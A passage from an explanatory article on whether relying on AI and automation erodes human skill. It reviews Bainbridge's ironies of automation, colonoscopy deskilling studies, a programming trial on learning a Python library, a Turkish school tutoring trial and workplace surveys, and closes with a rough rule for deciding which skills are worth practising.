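3. People build and keep that skill mainly by doing the work and seeing the results.
4. People who only supervise the automation therefore lose the skill or never gain it.
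5. The cases left to them are harder than average, so they need more skill than before.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge supported the third step partly with studies of plant operators. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while beginners overshoot in both directions. An expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading indicates a fault or their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades without use, as with a subject last studied for a school exam, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace it.

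In 1983, when former manual operators still monitored many automated plants, Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Many people who now check AI output similarly learned to write reports or code before the tools existed.

Some of the trouble people have in taking over from automation comes from poor situation awareness, not lost skill. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

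The argument that long reliance erodes skill covers both losing a skill and never acquiring one. People can also keep a skill but lose confidence in it. To detect a loss, researchers have to compare what people can do without the tool before and after a period of using it. To see whether a tool stops people learning, they can compare learners who had it with learners who did not. They can measure confidence by asking people how confident they are.

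### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared roughly three months before the tool was introduced with three months after.

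| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, their detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

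Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

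The patients examined after AI was introduced were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, including a drop of 12 percentage points from 39.7% at one centre. This could happen without AI, because an unusually high rate in one three-month period tends to be followed by a more ordinary rate in the next.

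Even if the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without it in the later period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. Such a lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The researchers also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change by themselves in a few months. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the doctors were declining anyway, but it also makes a rapid loss of skill less plausible.

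An explanation that involves only unaided work does not easily account for the result with the AI on. Trials have found that such tools raise detection by about eight points on average, yet detection with AI was lower than it had been before the AI was introduced. This difference could be due to chance or to something that affected every examination, such as crowded clinics. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

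### Follow-up in Norway and elsewhere

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian study that followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, because the national register records this without waiting for a laboratory result.

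| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a small lasting decline but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

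There are reasons for caution here too. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

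The timing may explain why the two results differ. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary decline would matter to a hospital that intends to keep the AI, since its doctors would still have to work without it on days when it failed. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced.

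*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Claims that AI is already making doctors less able therefore depend heavily on that study, which covered four clinics over one winter.

### Programmers who learned less

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is better, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial with 52 programmers, carried out at Anthropic. All of them knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

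The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though it is closer to 15%. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging, which means finding faults in code and their causes. People without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. Debugging is also the skill programmers need to check an AI's code. When Dissanayake and colleagues hid faults in an agent's work, beginners fixed far fewer than advanced programmers.

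Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
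| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Someone who already understood the subject could ask better questions and would have scored higher anyway.

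The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial does not show how much either group would have known a month later. Like many employers, the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, which gave nobody a reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents, because writing a request to a chatbot at least makes people think about the problem.

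The programmers who used AI reported learning less, so they seem to have been partly aware of the effect. That awareness may not be enough to make people stop using AI. In two early versions of the trial, 35% and then about 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

### A school trial with two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial at a high school in Turkey. It took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, students practised mathematics their teachers had already covered.

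The control group, one of three groups in the study, worked with textbooks and notes. The researchers gave the other students either GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model with extra instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, teachers contributed to these instructions, and GPT Tutor was meant to guide students with hints instead of giving them the answer.

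*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues found that students had tried to use it as a "crutch".

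The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. Its users' practice scores had more than doubled, but Bastani and colleagues do not claim that these users ended up ahead of the control group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tutors were a great success.

Hints from a language model can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. The ChatGPT group learned more than the group without help, and about as much as the group with tutors' hints. So the harm in Turkey probably came from how easily students could get answers, not from using AI as such.

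At work, people often want the finished result without planning to learn anything. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without a technical background to do data science. The consultants could no longer do it once the AI was gone, and the researchers compared the tool to an exoskeleton. The consultants had never learned data science, so they did not lose a skill, but they may still be in trouble if their employer starts to see them as data scientists and asks them to check such work.

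### Critical thinking in a survey of workers

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and reported whether they had thought critically during each one and how much effort it had taken. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Many said their work had shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into something larger.

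Lee and colleagues asked people about their own thinking but did not test their ability, and a single survey cannot show a decline. People who think less about a task may still be thinking enough, since they may have good reason to be confident in the AI for routine jobs. Lee and colleagues point out that a person who uses a draft unchanged may have judged it carefully first.

People are also unreliable judges of their own performance. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to be better at noticing whether they reason less well than a year ago. Self-reports are better evidence of how confident people feel and whether the work feels like their own.

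### Confidence and ownership

*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Scientific Reports*. About 270 professionals in management, communications and human resources did a writing task like those in their jobs. The researchers told some to write it themselves, some to develop their own ideas with an AI, and some to copy and paste what the AI produced. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

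After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than those who had written alone. They also rated their work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task without AI. People who had worked on their own ideas with the AI did not differ much from those who had written alone.

Copying the AI's text initially raised people's enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. When they had to write the second text themselves, their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written everything themselves. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks the easy first task made people reluctant to go back to manual work, and that seeing the AI do it well made them feel dispensable.

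Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute these feelings to the copying. There is weaker support for the conclusion in Tkacik's article that the damage "cannot be easily undone", because the experiment lasted only 20 to 30 minutes and gave participants a single manual task in which to recover. The ratings also do not show that anybody wrote worse. A person may feel less able to write a memo and still write it as well as before, though if she doubts herself she will probably give the next one to AI.

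*Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), also reports that using AI reduced the sense of meaning and ownership among 408 participants, though less among those satisfied with their jobs. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people judged identical advertising slogans more harshly when a label said that AI had made them. The label slightly lowered how meaningful they found the task and had a larger effect on how much effort they wanted to put in. These participants had not used AI themselves, so some of the loss of meaning may come from beliefs about AI-made work.

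Confidence is sometimes higher among people who use AI more. In *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, Zhang, Zhang and Dong (2026) surveyed 541 employees of Chinese technology companies. Those who used AI more were less sure what their role was, but more confident that they could take on a wider range of work. This need not contradict the copying experiment, because someone can feel capable of more with AI and less without it. Survey questions that mention only "confidence" will mix the two.

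### Skills that may not be worth keeping

People have worried about lost abilities many times before. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Few clients would want their accountant to spend work time practicing long division.

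The case for letting some skills go is strong. Practice takes time that people could spend on something more useful, and a tool that does the job better also benefits the people it serves. Patients of the less experienced Norwegian doctors were better off with the AI on. Even Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because syntax errors are easy to correct with an AI query or a web search.

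Whether a skill is dispensable depends first on what happens when the tool is unavailable. Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants still applies well here. If stopping causes few problems, the system can stop, and nobody needs the skill. If a failure does its damage within seconds, people are too slow to help, so the system needs automatic protection. If that is impossible and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Human skill matters when stopping causes serious problems and there is time to act. Most office letters can wait until an AI assistant is working again, but a doctor whose AI fails halfway through a colonoscopy has to carry on without it.

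The tool must also be better on the cases that matter, and this may not be clear from its average score. Suppose an AI correctly settles 98 of every 100 insurance claims and passes the other two to a claims handler. Those two are likely to be the hardest, and she no longer sees the 98 easier ones she would have learned from. If the AI also can't tell which claims are too hard for it, she won't see the hard ones either.

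The most common reason to keep a skill is to be able to check the tool's work. People can forget long division because calculators almost never get it wrong. A language model's errors, such as the invented book in Deloitte's report, can be hard to spot for anyone who doesn't know the subject. Anthropic gives the same reason for studying programmers, who will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work. Automatic tests or a second AI can do some of the checking, but somebody still has to know whether the tests are any good. Bainbridge raised a similar problem when asking who would notice that an alarm system had stopped working.

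Practicing a skill that looks obsolete can also teach people another one. The programmers who wrote their own code in Trio learned to debug by fixing their mistakes, even though nobody may need to remember its exact commands.

A rough calculation can help decide whether to keep practising. It pays when

times the skill is needed in a year × hours it saves each time > hours of practice in a year

Suppose an analyst needs 12 hours of practice a year to stay good at building a budget by hand. If her AI tool is unavailable twice a year and the skill saves her four hours each time, the practice takes more time than it saves. If the skill also lets her catch one error a year that would have taken 40 hours to fix, it saves 48 hours in total and the practice is well worth it. With numbers like these, checking for errors is a much stronger reason to keep the skill than preparing for outages. This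 calculation leaves out errors that can't be fixed.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. She warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to cover general problem-solving as well as known failures. An office could similarly have staff write an occasional report without AI, then compare it with the tool's version.

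Occasional practice without AI suits people who already have the skill. Trainees need much more practice, and employers have less reason to pay for it. Shen and Tamkin note that, in many studies, AI speeds up the least experienced workers the most. Employers therefore lose the most output when they make the people with the most left to learn work without it. If trainees don't get that practice, the lack of skill may become apparent only years later, when the colleagues who learned the work by hand have retired, and it may affect a different employer.
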